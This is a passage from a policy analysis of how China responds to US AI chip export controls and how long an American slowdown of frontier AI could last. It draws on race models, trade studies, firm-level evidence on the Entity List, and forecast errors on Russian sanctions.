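or 1 if that is smaller. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader takes a 50% risk of disaster. If export controls widen the lead to 0.45, the risk falls to 25%. But if the controls also raise enmity to 0.9, the risk goes back to 50%. This is a useful warning for anyone who treats a larger lead as safety in the bank, though each team moves only once and its capability never changes, so the model can't show a laggard catching up.

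In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for progress in alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

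A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, so if both race, profits grow at α − β. In the simplest case, the hazard of disaster is the same at any height above the threshold. Staying level with safety is then better for both firms than racing forever if that hazard is more than

(1 − g)(α − β).

For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the chance of disaster has to exceed roughly one in ten a year (a hazard of 0.10) for both firms to do better by pacing. Even then, each firm might prefer to move ahead of the other. Fudenberg and Koh show that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing when it is high. In between, both are stable and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other, so a forecaster who knew every parameter would still not know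 which would happen.

In their pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it is some distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the rival draws level, both slow down. An analyst who saw only the gap closing would report that the leader was giving up its lead, and would miss that this was a step towards mutual restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China. Their model fits the two countries only loosely, since it assumes that both players have the same top speed and that neither learns from the other's work. They also found that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts.

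Models of economic coercion deal with dependence more directly. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, 2024) models a dominant country that gains influence by threatening to cut others off. The other countries move first and can use taxes, subsidies and similar policies to rely less on the dominant country, but they give up some gains from trade by doing so. One of the main results is that the dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply, so a little diversification can make a target much more secure.

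A standard formula from trade economics shows why. If a buyer spends a share ω on one supplier and loses it, the cost of getting the same service rises by a factor of

(1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

where σ measures how easily the buyer can switch. Take σ = 3. Losing a supplier with 90% of the market, about what Nvidia had in China before the controls, raises the cost 3.2-fold. Losing one with 50% raises it only 1.4-fold.

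If Beijing thinks this way, America's ability to impose a control is enough to make China build its own chips, even if no control is imposed. Refusing the H200 would then make sense as insurance. The keep-up game can't explain that refusal, though it would also fit the view that Beijing was bargaining.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Governments also react to forecasts. Suppose the gap will be 4 months if Washington leaves its rules alone and 9 months if it tightens them, and that Washington tightens them only when a respected forecaster predicts a gap of less than 6 months. Any forecast below 6 months then leads to tighter rules and a gap of 9 months, while any other forecast leads to unchanged rules and a gap of 4 months, so no single published number can be correct.

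*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt, studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. A prediction rule is stable if it is still the best one for the data that appear after people have reacted to it. The paper shows that repeatedly refitting the rule to new data leads to a stable rule if the reactions are mild enough. For example, suppose the gap is 10 − 0.5f months when the published forecast is f months, and each new forecast equals the last gap. A first forecast of 4 produces a gap of 8, followed by gaps of 6, 7 and 6.5, and the sequence settles near 6.7. If the coefficient were −1.5, each revision would overshoot by more than the last, unless the first forecast was exactly 4, which is the stable value in that case.

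A forecaster can avoid most of this problem by publishing one forecast for each policy. A forecast of a 4-month gap if the rules stay and a 9-month gap if they tighten is correct whichever policy Washington chooses. But Chinese officials who read that tighter rules would set them back five months have a reason to prepare for them, and that preparation would make the 9-month forecast wrong.

### Little data and some war games

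An estimate of φ would ideally draw on many episodes in which Washington changed the rules and China responded, but there were only six before November 2026. Even if each were a clean experiment giving an independent estimate of φ, with a standard deviation of 1 between them, an average of 1 would have a 95% interval of about 0 to 2. That range includes both no response and a response strong enough to make the control counterproductive.

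Data on how much China depends on American models are even scarcer. In June 2026, according to Bloomfield and Gordon, the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, which in effect shut them down worldwide, and lifted the order 18 days later. If the order had lasted a year, it would have been a good test of what happens to Chinese labs without new American models to learn from.

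*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a laboratory race took their cue from their opponent's last move, and that those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Both findings are mildly encouraging for pacing, since a leader who slows down is acting safely and also narrowing the gap. But the players were not deciding for a country or a company, so the experiment is limited evidence of how governments and companies would behave.

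War games use people who know more about the decision. Teams play Washington and Beijing, an umpire works out the consequences, and the analysts watch what the teams do. The main advantage is that a team can think of a response the modeller left out. *The First Battle of the Next War* (CSIS, 2023) played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, varying the assumptions to see which ones mattered. Researchers could study chip controls or an American slowdown in the same way, changing only the American policy between games and comparing what the Beijing teams do.

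Comparing war games played under different US policies would give a rough reaction function, but not reliable probabilities. For example, seven of ten Beijing teams might launch a crash programme under one policy and three of ten under another. A difference at least that large would occur about 18% of the time even if the policy had no effect. The players are also usually Americans guessing what Chinese officials would do. War games are most useful for finding options to include in a model, and for choosing scenarios when a handful of officials make the decision.

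### How long a slowdown could last

China's response matters most for American pacing, which is also where the evidence is thinnest. Suppose China is 7 months behind, measured in months of full-speed American progress, and American labs drop to half speed. If China's speed doesn't change, it gains half a month every month and catches up in 14 months.

Some Chinese progress depends on American progress, however. Let m be the share of China's speed that rises and falls with America's, and u the American speed as a fraction of the maximum. China's speed is then (1 − m) + mu, and the gap closes after

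7 / [(1 − m)(1 − u)] months.

| Share of Chinese progress that tracks the US (m) | Months to close, US at half speed | Months to close, US stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 7 |
| Half | 28 | 14 |
| Four fifths | 70 | 35 |

In this model, the last column is also the extra time that a slowdown gains before China catches up, however severe the slowdown is. If half of China's progress tracks America's and American labs run at half speed, China catches up after 28 months. The labs have made 14 months of progress by then, so they have gained 14 months for safety work. Stopping completely also gains 14 months.

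AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In the formula, that implies m is between one third and two thirds. According to the proposal, pacing by the United States alone could gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

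The formula may have the wrong form, though. Chinese labs can keep copying existing American models when American labs slow down, but they have less left to copy as the gap shrinks. Suppose instead that a fifth of China's current speed comes from its own work and the rest is proportional to the gap. This still fits today's steady gap of 7 months. If American labs then go to half speed, the gap shrinks to 3.7 months after a year, versus 5.8 in the table's model with m at four fifths. But it never closes, settling at about 2.6 months. Compared with the table's model, this one makes pacing look worse over one year but better over five. The record so far isn't enough to tell which model is more accurate.

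In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people debating pacing should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, made up of domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and Chinese engineers' use of American models. They single out distillation because it may matter a lot and can be fixed.

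This is the right question, but the American-derived part of Chinese progress is not the same as m. Smuggled chips and returning researchers keep contributing when American labs slow down. Only the contributions that depend on an advancing frontier, such as distillation, are lost. The order of the policies also matters. If American labs stopped distillation before slowing down, Chinese progress would be slower from the start but largely independent of American progress, so the slowdown would not reduce it much further.

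The Substack essay *America First* concludes that pacing might not need a treaty if Chinese labs mostly follow American ones. It describes this as speculation and recommends measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. The evidence on distillation so far gives no firm number for that share.

### Can the United States afford it?

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, bases the case for pacing mainly on the US advantage in computing power rather than its lead in months. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's research speed with under a third of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. It could also use twice as much compute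 for research as the Chinese lab and still extend its lead. With equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China.

Parrack also doubts that pacing slows AI development much. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of that delay. A slowdown would also give labs time to protect their models from theft, which could otherwise erase the US lead overnight.

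Parrack's argument is vulnerable because the American lab's 3.5-fold compute advantage depends on how China now organises its labs. If Beijing pooled the compute of three equally large labs, that advantage would fall to about 1.2, and the American lab would need 86% of its compute just to keep level, leaving little for safety. The effect on a single lab would be about the same if the national compute ratio fell from nine to three, as it could by 2030 under loose export rules and a rapid increase in Chinese chip production. The argument is much stronger if controls hold and China doesn't pool its compute, so pacing and export controls are complements.

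*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think pacing would let China win the race misjudge China's capabilities. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had helped to show that the United States was ahead. The forecasts were wrong because they relied on what Soviet factories could produce, and Khrushchev chose to build few of his cumbersome first missiles. But today's gap is easier to observe, since anyone can test a released Chinese model. The open question is what China would do after an American slowdown, and we can't infer that from the missile gap.

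An opponent of pacing could argue that the lead is only months long, which leaves little room for error. Chinese labs are also good in their own right, and analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, that training on American models is not the only explanation for their gains. Most importantly, an American slowdown would make first place attainable. In some of the earlier race models that Fudenberg and Koh build on, laggards become discouraged when they are far behind, which suggests that they would try harder as the leader came within reach. If half of China's progress tracks America's but Beijing responds to the slowdown by raising its pace by a quarter of a month per month, the gap closes in 14 months instead of 28, as fast as if China had never depended on American labs.

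Beijing has not offered to slow down either. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry dismissed a call for pacing from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "fearmongering". Singer thinks this reflects current geopolitics, and that Beijing may reconsider if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

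AI Futures Project responds that the United States can speed up again if China gets too close. How well this works depends on how quickly Washington would notice. If Chinese labs make 0.75 months of progress per calendar month and American labs make 0.5, a four-month delay in noticing shortens the American lead by one month. But if Chinese labs have automated much of their research and make three months of progress per month, the United States would lose ten months over the same delay, more than its whole lead. Chinese labs' progress has been fairly easy to follow because they release their models openly, but they would have less reason to do so once a strong release could end the American slowdown.

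## How Chinese firms and labs responded to controls

Forecasters who model China's response to the controls need to estimate how strong it is, and the main evidence is what Chinese firms have done since the controls began. The firms have clearly adapted, but it is harder to say how much of this the controls caused, because Chinese labs would have wanted cheaper training and better domestic chips under any American policy.

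### Buying early

Some Chinese firms adapted before any control applied to them. In April 2018 Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE from its American suppliers. The next year YMTC, a large Chinese memory maker, began removing American equipment from its supply chain, with more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff working on this full time. Allen told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that YMTC faced no significant American controls then. It was preparing for controls it feared, so some of a control's effects may appear in the years before it is imposed.

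Stockpiling is better documented for chipmaking supplies than for AI chips. According to *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), Chinese firms stockpiled high-bandwidth memory and also bought lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML for years after Washington restricted American chipmaking technology, until the Dutch government limited those sales too.

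EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) cites a researcher's estimate that about a third of the AI computing capacity inside China comes from chips that firms either imported before a control or bought under licence. The estimate doesn't separate the two, so it gives only an upper limit on the share from chips stockpiled before a control.

### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

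Nvidia also adapted to the controls. After the October 2022 rules, it sold Chinese customers the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. The 2023 density limit covered the H800, and ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, notes that Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. A forecaster who modelled only China's choices would have missed both chips, because an American company designed them.

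The size of this channel is fairly well established because the sales were legal. According to AI Frontiers, China imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same result. Allen interprets this as the effect of training large models on H800s instead of H100s. If so, each H800 did a quarter to half the work of an H100 in that training.

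### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent more than twice as much computing power abroad as they get from smuggled chips. Customs data indicate that Malaysia's server exports to China rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct chip sales. A researcher cited by EconoTimes says smuggling seems to have peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025. The apparent decline may only mean that smugglers have become better at hiding shipments since 2025. But prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, which suggests that supply tightened, or at least failed to keep up with demand.

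The same researcher estimates that Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips, and chips that firms imported early or under licence each provide about a third of the capacity inside China. In ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese-made chips are half of that total and smuggled chips are a quarter. The estimates are too far apart to show how smuggling responded to any particular rule.

In the largest known case, which continued until 2024, a shell company illegally obtained more than 2 million chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made to Huawei's order. AI Frontiers describes this as a larger source of chips for Huawei than China's own factories.

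Renting overseas chips is also well documented, since much of it was legal. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access to overseas chips could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's estimate of the current share is similar, so before the November rule analysts expected rented capacity to grow about as fast as China's total AI compute.

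The controls probably caused much of the renting, because a lab that could buy the same chips at home would have less reason to use them in Malaysia. But companies such as Alibaba also serve customers abroad and would have needed some overseas capacity anyway.

### Getting more from less compute

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models are the best-known example of a Chinese lab using scarce chips well. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or roughly eight weeks. This excludes earlier research and experiments. R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations in total, compared with perhaps 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI calls the o1 figure speculative and thinks that many claims about how cheap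 R1 was are overstated.

The controls may explain some of this efficiency. A lab with few chips has more reason to risk an untested method that could save a lot of compute, while a lab with many chips loses more if a huge training run fails. But R1 also came after o1, and reproducing a result usually takes less work than finding it. Epoch AI notes that several labs built reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less compute.

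More recent models show labs designing around the chips they can get. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said that it had trained a model called LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, but it uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimate the training compute with a standard rule of thumb:

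calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

Training LongCat on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, a thirty-third of what it would need if every parameter were active. Meituan's chips had so little memory that memory limited training more than processing speed did, so the company spread the model across the cluster in six different ways and replaced some of the calculation with looking up stored patterns. Meituan's account is technically plausible, but outsiders can't verify it. LongCat performs well below the leading models.

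Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a stronger model that also keeps most of its parameters idle. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that training it took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ calculations, assuming Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. They estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips could do this in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s could in theory do it in five days. The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a new model, because labs first test many designs. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

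In the invented example, this kind of adaptation corresponds to a larger weight on foreign compute.

### Learning from American models

Distillation also saves compute. Epoch AI describes an experiment with R1 as the stronger model and several of Alibaba's Qwen models as the pupils.

| Model | Active parameters (billions) | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Competition maths (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
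|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 32 | 73% | 94% | 62% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 7 | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Qwen trained on R1's outputs | 1.5 | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on ordinary competition mathematics but does only a little better than guessing on the four-choice science questions. A forecaster who relied on mathematics benchmarks would therefore overestimate how much of the gap distillation had closed.

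Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not ten-fold. That would leave a large gap, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs Z.AI and MiniMax combined. Distillation also can't replace all of a model's training by trial and error.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens, and it is possible to distill R1 with around 4 billion, so that was probably enough data to matter. Anthropic wants stricter controls, so its accusations need outside confirmation. The volume of data also does not show how much the models improved.

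Chinese labs would use distillation even without the controls, though scarce chips make it more valuable to them. Olmo 3, an openly released American model, also relied partly on distillation to beat the best open models of its size with about a sixth of the training tokens.

### Beijing's own restrictions

Beijing has blocked the H200 at customs and discouraged Chinese firms from buying American chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes a reported plan to cap the number of advanced AI chips that firms may import. If Beijing adopted a cap to escape American pressure, that would be strong evidence that the controls changed its aims. The evidence so far is mostly press reports about unpublished instructions, although Nvidia's lack of H200 revenue from China in early 2026 is consistent with them.

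China's government began favoring domestic technology before the AI chip rules. By 2020 the Communist Party's Central Office had ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years. Allen argues that the 2018 ZTE case made a great impression on China's leaders. The order was therefore probably in part a response to American controls, though not the ones analysts usually study.

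Despite years of state support, Chinese firms had only about 10–15% of the domestic market for chipmaking equipment before the allied controls tightened, partly because Chinese chipmakers didn't want their machines. Their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025, according to CSIS. This supports the argument that controls solve a coordination problem by giving domestic suppliers customers. But, as with AI chips, a higher share is weak evidence of higher output.

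Allen is also sceptical, because China made its fastest progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States applied no export controls. He argues that within the chip industry, the complexity of each market predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls. He accepts that controls made China want self-reliance more, but doubts that wanting it is enough to produce better machines.

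Some of the extra effort may also have been wasted. AI Frontiers mentions reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle and suggests, on evidence it calls weak, that the controls led state-owned firms to buy chips for political reasons.

### What studies of firms found

Economists have tried to isolate the effect of controls by comparing affected firms with similar unaffected ones, before and after a rule. Most of these studies concern the Entity List, a US government list of foreign companies that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Officials usually refuse these licences.

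Crosignani and colleagues, in a staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared Chinese firms that the US government placed on the Entity List or two related lists with unlisted Chinese firms that had American suppliers. The comparison ran from three years before each listing to three years after. The results, converted to percentages, imply that listed firms ended 70–76% more relationships with American suppliers than they otherwise would have, and began 49–60% more with Chinese suppliers. Their total number of suppliers barely changed. Listed firms' suppliers in US-allied countries earned 14–17% more revenue.

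These results show quick substitution, but only 211 of about 271,000 yearly observations come from listed firms. Counting suppliers also doesn't show whether a new supplier's product is as good as the old one's. American sellers went further than the rules required, ending 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that weren't on any list.

The best evidence that controls spur innovation comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only products in the dropped ones. The sample covers about 10,400 firms from 2000 to 2013.

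Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5% and total imports of them fell by 55.4%, so other countries only partly replaced American sellers. Affected firms raised R&D spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed more than four times as many related patents, but from a very low base of about 0.02 a year per supplier before the rule, compared with 0.09 after it.

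When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely, the rise in patents remained but the rise in R&D was no longer statistically significant. Officials had dropped the 18 products partly because those products mattered less to the military, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Imports of controlled products were also already rising slightly before 2007, perhaps because firms were buying ahead of the rule. Affected firms adapted only partly. They tried harder to innovate, but their sales were still 3.4% lower and their capital 5.7% lower than they would otherwise have been.

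*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found much larger damage from the Entity List. It used financial data on public and private Chinese companies from 2012 to 2024 to compare listed firms with unlisted ones. Listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but didn't push firms towards insolvency. The main weakness is that a listed company can move business into a new, related company that the data don't connect to it, which may explain some of the lost revenue.

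Four other studies reach conflicting conclusions about whether listing makes firms innovate more: *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2025), *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025), *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025), and *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang).

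| Study | Sample and comparison | Effect of being on the Entity List | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 firms on the list and unlisted firms with similar patent records, to 2021 | Fewer and lower-quality patents | Firms that lose foreign markets may file fewer patents without inventing less |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Matched firms, 2015–2022 | No rise in R&D, although assets fell | R&D spending measures effort, not results |
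| Zhang and colleagues | Companies on mainland Chinese stock exchanges, 2017–2022 | More R&D and patent applications | Firms can file more patents without inventing more |
| Yu and colleagues | Chinese stock-market companies, 2010–2017 | Less innovation in the short term, because imported inputs got worse | The data end before Washington greatly expanded the list in 2018 |

Cao and colleagues found that the damage came mainly from lost collaboration with American inventors, and that firms with many patents of their own suffered less. This may explain some of the disagreement, because the 2007 rule restricted goods, while being placed on the Entity List can also cut firms off from the people they work with. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) also suggests that knowledge flows less freely. In restricted fields, American patent filings in China fell by 12–40%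 relative to other fields. Chinese filings abroad fell too, but companies file patents where they expect to sell, so this may reflect shrinking markets more than a loss of knowledge.

More innovation can also accompany worse business results. Han, Jiang and Mei studied technology decoupling using patents and company accounts. Crosignani and colleagues cite this study as evidence that controls boosted domestic innovation, while Cao and colleagues cite it as evidence of harm to the performance of firms in the restricted fields.

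The studies agree most closely about suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed firms turned to new Chinese suppliers, Liu and colleagues found that those suppliers patented more, and Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents among firms whose technology the listed fields use. In AI, the equivalent suppliers make chips, memory and equipment. This evidence gives some support to the claim that controls speed up China's domestic ramp, but much less to the claim that they strengthen the restricted firms themselves.

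A forecaster can't estimate the strength of China's national response, φ in the invented example, from these studies. If Beijing reacts to a control by subsidising the whole chip industry, listed and unlisted firms both benefit, so comparing them misses the benefit. If unlisted firms take business from listed ones, the comparison overstates the national damage. Patents and company revenue are also weak proxies for the quality of AI models.

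### The delays of November 2026

The November rule on overseas data centres led to the first reports of how leading labs expect to respond to losing rented chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases, usually about six months, to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. This is a worst case, since the rule doesn't ban renting outright.

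Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but hadn't done so by the 26th. One source attributed the delay partly to better American safeguards against distillation. The new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. EconoTimes blames the latest chip restrictions for the delay, but lost chips are unlikely to explain it, because existing data centres have until February to get a licence. The delay is better evidence that Z.AI depended on American models than that the rule works.

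Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and that training the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). But another Tencent executive saw no impact on its cloud business, because that business mostly runs existing models, which it can do on surprisingly few Chinese chips.

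Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one GB300 is equivalent to three to five of Huawei's chips for running models and eight to ten for training them. This supports Tencent's account over AI Frontiers' 2025 suggestion that controls hamper serving models to users more than training them.

Alibaba said it was too early to know the effect on its Qwen models. Its cloud revenue grew 53% in the latest quarter, and it expects growth to slow to between 30% and 45%, then recover to at least 50% by 2028, when its own chip production should have grown. In effect, Alibaba predicts it will adapt within about two years. The forecast is useful because investors can check it, although Alibaba has an interest in reassuring them.

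Early delays will not show whether Alibaba is right. In the hypothetical example, China waits six months before increasing its domestic effort, so the data from those months are the same whether it later responds strongly or not at all.

Moonshot's forecast can be treated the same way. It announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so its next major model would normally come in January 2027. If that model instead comes in July 2027, with the progress that used to take six months, Moonshot will be six months further behind than it would have been. If it then finds other chips and returns to its old schedule, the following model will come in January 2028, and the delay will stay at six months. If it can't, that model will come in July 2028, and the delay will grow to twelve months. Moonshot's release dates would be the same in both cases until January 2028.

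Release dates are also a poor measure of progress. On 23 November, with GLM-5.5 late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing smaller model. Tencent had been releasing a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), a Chinese-language report from the news site Phoenix. Tencent's releases give analysts more frequent data than Moonshot's, but the company could keep to its schedule by making each new version a smaller improvement. Analysts would therefore need test scores as well as release dates.

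Chip prices may reveal adaptation sooner than Chinese firms' models do. The Business Times reported that the cost of renting Nvidia's advanced B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, between the end of October and 24 November. Some Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If the rule is binding, chips should become more expensive for Chinese firms and cheaper for others. If Chinese firms find new sources, that price difference should shrink again, probably well before the new supply affects their models.

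### Efficiency gains that both sides can use

GLM-5.4 has about 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is right, it is a real achievement and may well be a response to scarce chips, but it doesn't necessarily mean the gap will narrow.

If the design lets Z.AI get the same result from a third of the compute, the saving is worth about nine months of progress by the rough formula used earlier. Z.AI keeps that advantage only until American labs adopt the design. Their compute then also goes three times as far, and a tenfold compute gap is still tenfold, as Epoch AI points out. American labs can often copy such ideas because Chinese labs release many of their models openly. Some methods help the side with more compute more, because they save a larger share of compute in bigger training runs.

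Other gains do narrow the gap. Z.AI is catching up if American labs had already found the same design and kept it secret. Techniques that make up for the small memory of Chinese chips help Meituan but do little for a lab with plenty of Nvidia's best chips. Distillation helps followers most, since a lab at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. A forecaster should ask of each Chinese efficiency gain whether American labs could use it, whether they already do, and how long they would take to adopt it. Counting all of GLM-5.4's saving as a lasting reduction in China's lag would overstate how far China has adapted.

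## What past sanctions show about forecast error

Early in 2022, forecasters had to predict how large economies would cope when trading partners suddenly cut them off, first Russia under Western sanctions and then Germany without Russian gas. They published numerical forecasts before both events, so their errors can be measured.

### Russia under sanctions

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about half of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from international payments and restricted sales of advanced technology. Nearly every forecaster expected a slump. In January, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had forecast 2.8% growth for 2022. Interfax's *IMF forecasts Russian economy will shrink 8.5% in 2022* (2022) reports that after the invasion the IMF expected GDP to fall by 8.5% that year and a further 2.3% in 2023. The World Bank expected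 a fall of 11.2% in 2022. NIESR, a British research institute, expected 12%, according to Economics Observatory's *How have the forecasts on the effect of sanctions on Russia*.

The forecasters inferred the damage from the sanctions. In an extract that bne IntelliNews reprinted, the World Bank predicted that simultaneous shocks to trade, foreign financing, banking and confidence would deprive Russia of investment and cut household spending.

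Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, first estimated that GDP fell by 2.1% in 2022, then revised the fall to 1.2% and later to 1.4%, the figure in Interfax's *Russian GDP grows 4.1% in 2024, as in 2023* (2025). Kasyanchuk's *GDP data* (early 2026) reports Rosstat growth figures of 4.1% for 2023, 4.9% for 2024 and 1% for 2025. A positive error in the table means that Russia did better than forecast.

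| Forecaster and date | Year forecast | Forecast growth (%) | Official growth (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, April 2022 | 2022 | −11.2 | −1.4 | 9.8 |
| IMF, April 2022 | 2022 | −8.5 | −1.4 | 7.1 |
| IMF, October 2022 | 2022 | −3.4 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| IMF, April 2022 | 2023 | −2.3 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| IMF, October 2022 | 2023 | −2.3 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| IMF, early 2023 | 2023 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
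| World Bank, after 2023 | 2024 | 2.2 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| World Bank, after 2023 | 2025 | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |

The IMF's April 2022 forecasts implied that Russia's economy would be 10.6% smaller in 2023 than in 2021. According to official figures, it was 2.6% larger.

Some of the error may come from the official figures. Alexey Vedev, an economist quoted by the Gaidar Institute in Moscow, was surprised by how much Rosstat raised its estimate of 2022 GDP. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Russia has since stopped publishing trade volumes. But even if GDP fell by 4% in 2022, nearly three times the official decline, the IMF's April forecast was still 4.5 points too low.

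### What the forecasters missed

Laura Solanko, who forecasts the Russian economy at the Bank of Finland, was one of those whose initial estimates were wrong. In *Why did initial estimates get Russian economic performance so wrong?*, she blames oil prices that were higher than forecasters expected, a group of sanctioning countries that was smaller than they expected, and a huge increase in government spending.

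Oil prices don't explain the IMF's error, however. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2022) assumed that oil would average $106.83 a barrel that year, but it averaged about $96. The IMF seems to have underestimated how much oil Russia could still sell. When it revised its 2022 forecast to −3.4% in October, it cited resilient crude exports, government support for the economy and restored confidence in the banks, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *IMF continues to refrain from macroeconomic forecasts for Ukraine for 2023* (2022).

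Russia could keep selling because much of the world did not join the sanctions. Importers and exporters rerouted their trade through China, India and Turkey, according to the Kennan Institute. Solanko had assumed that many more countries would join because so many had condemned the invasion at the United Nations.

The central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20%, and the authorities introduced capital controls, limiting how much money people and firms could move abroad. These measures ended the run on the rouble within weeks. The controls also broke with the open capital account that had been a cornerstone of Russian policy since the 1998 financial crisis. The government abandoned the other cornerstone, careful budgets, as it spent heavily on the war, raised soldiers' pay and subsidised loans to firms and home buyers. Solanko admits that forecasters took a while to grasp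 that the old policies were gone.

This is the mistake that Lucas warned about. The IMF says it assumes that governments will keep to their established policies. That is reasonable in normal times because forecasters don't have to guess at politics, but the sanctions gave Moscow a reason to change policy. The forecasters made the same mistake as the analyst in the invented example who holds China's home effort fixed.

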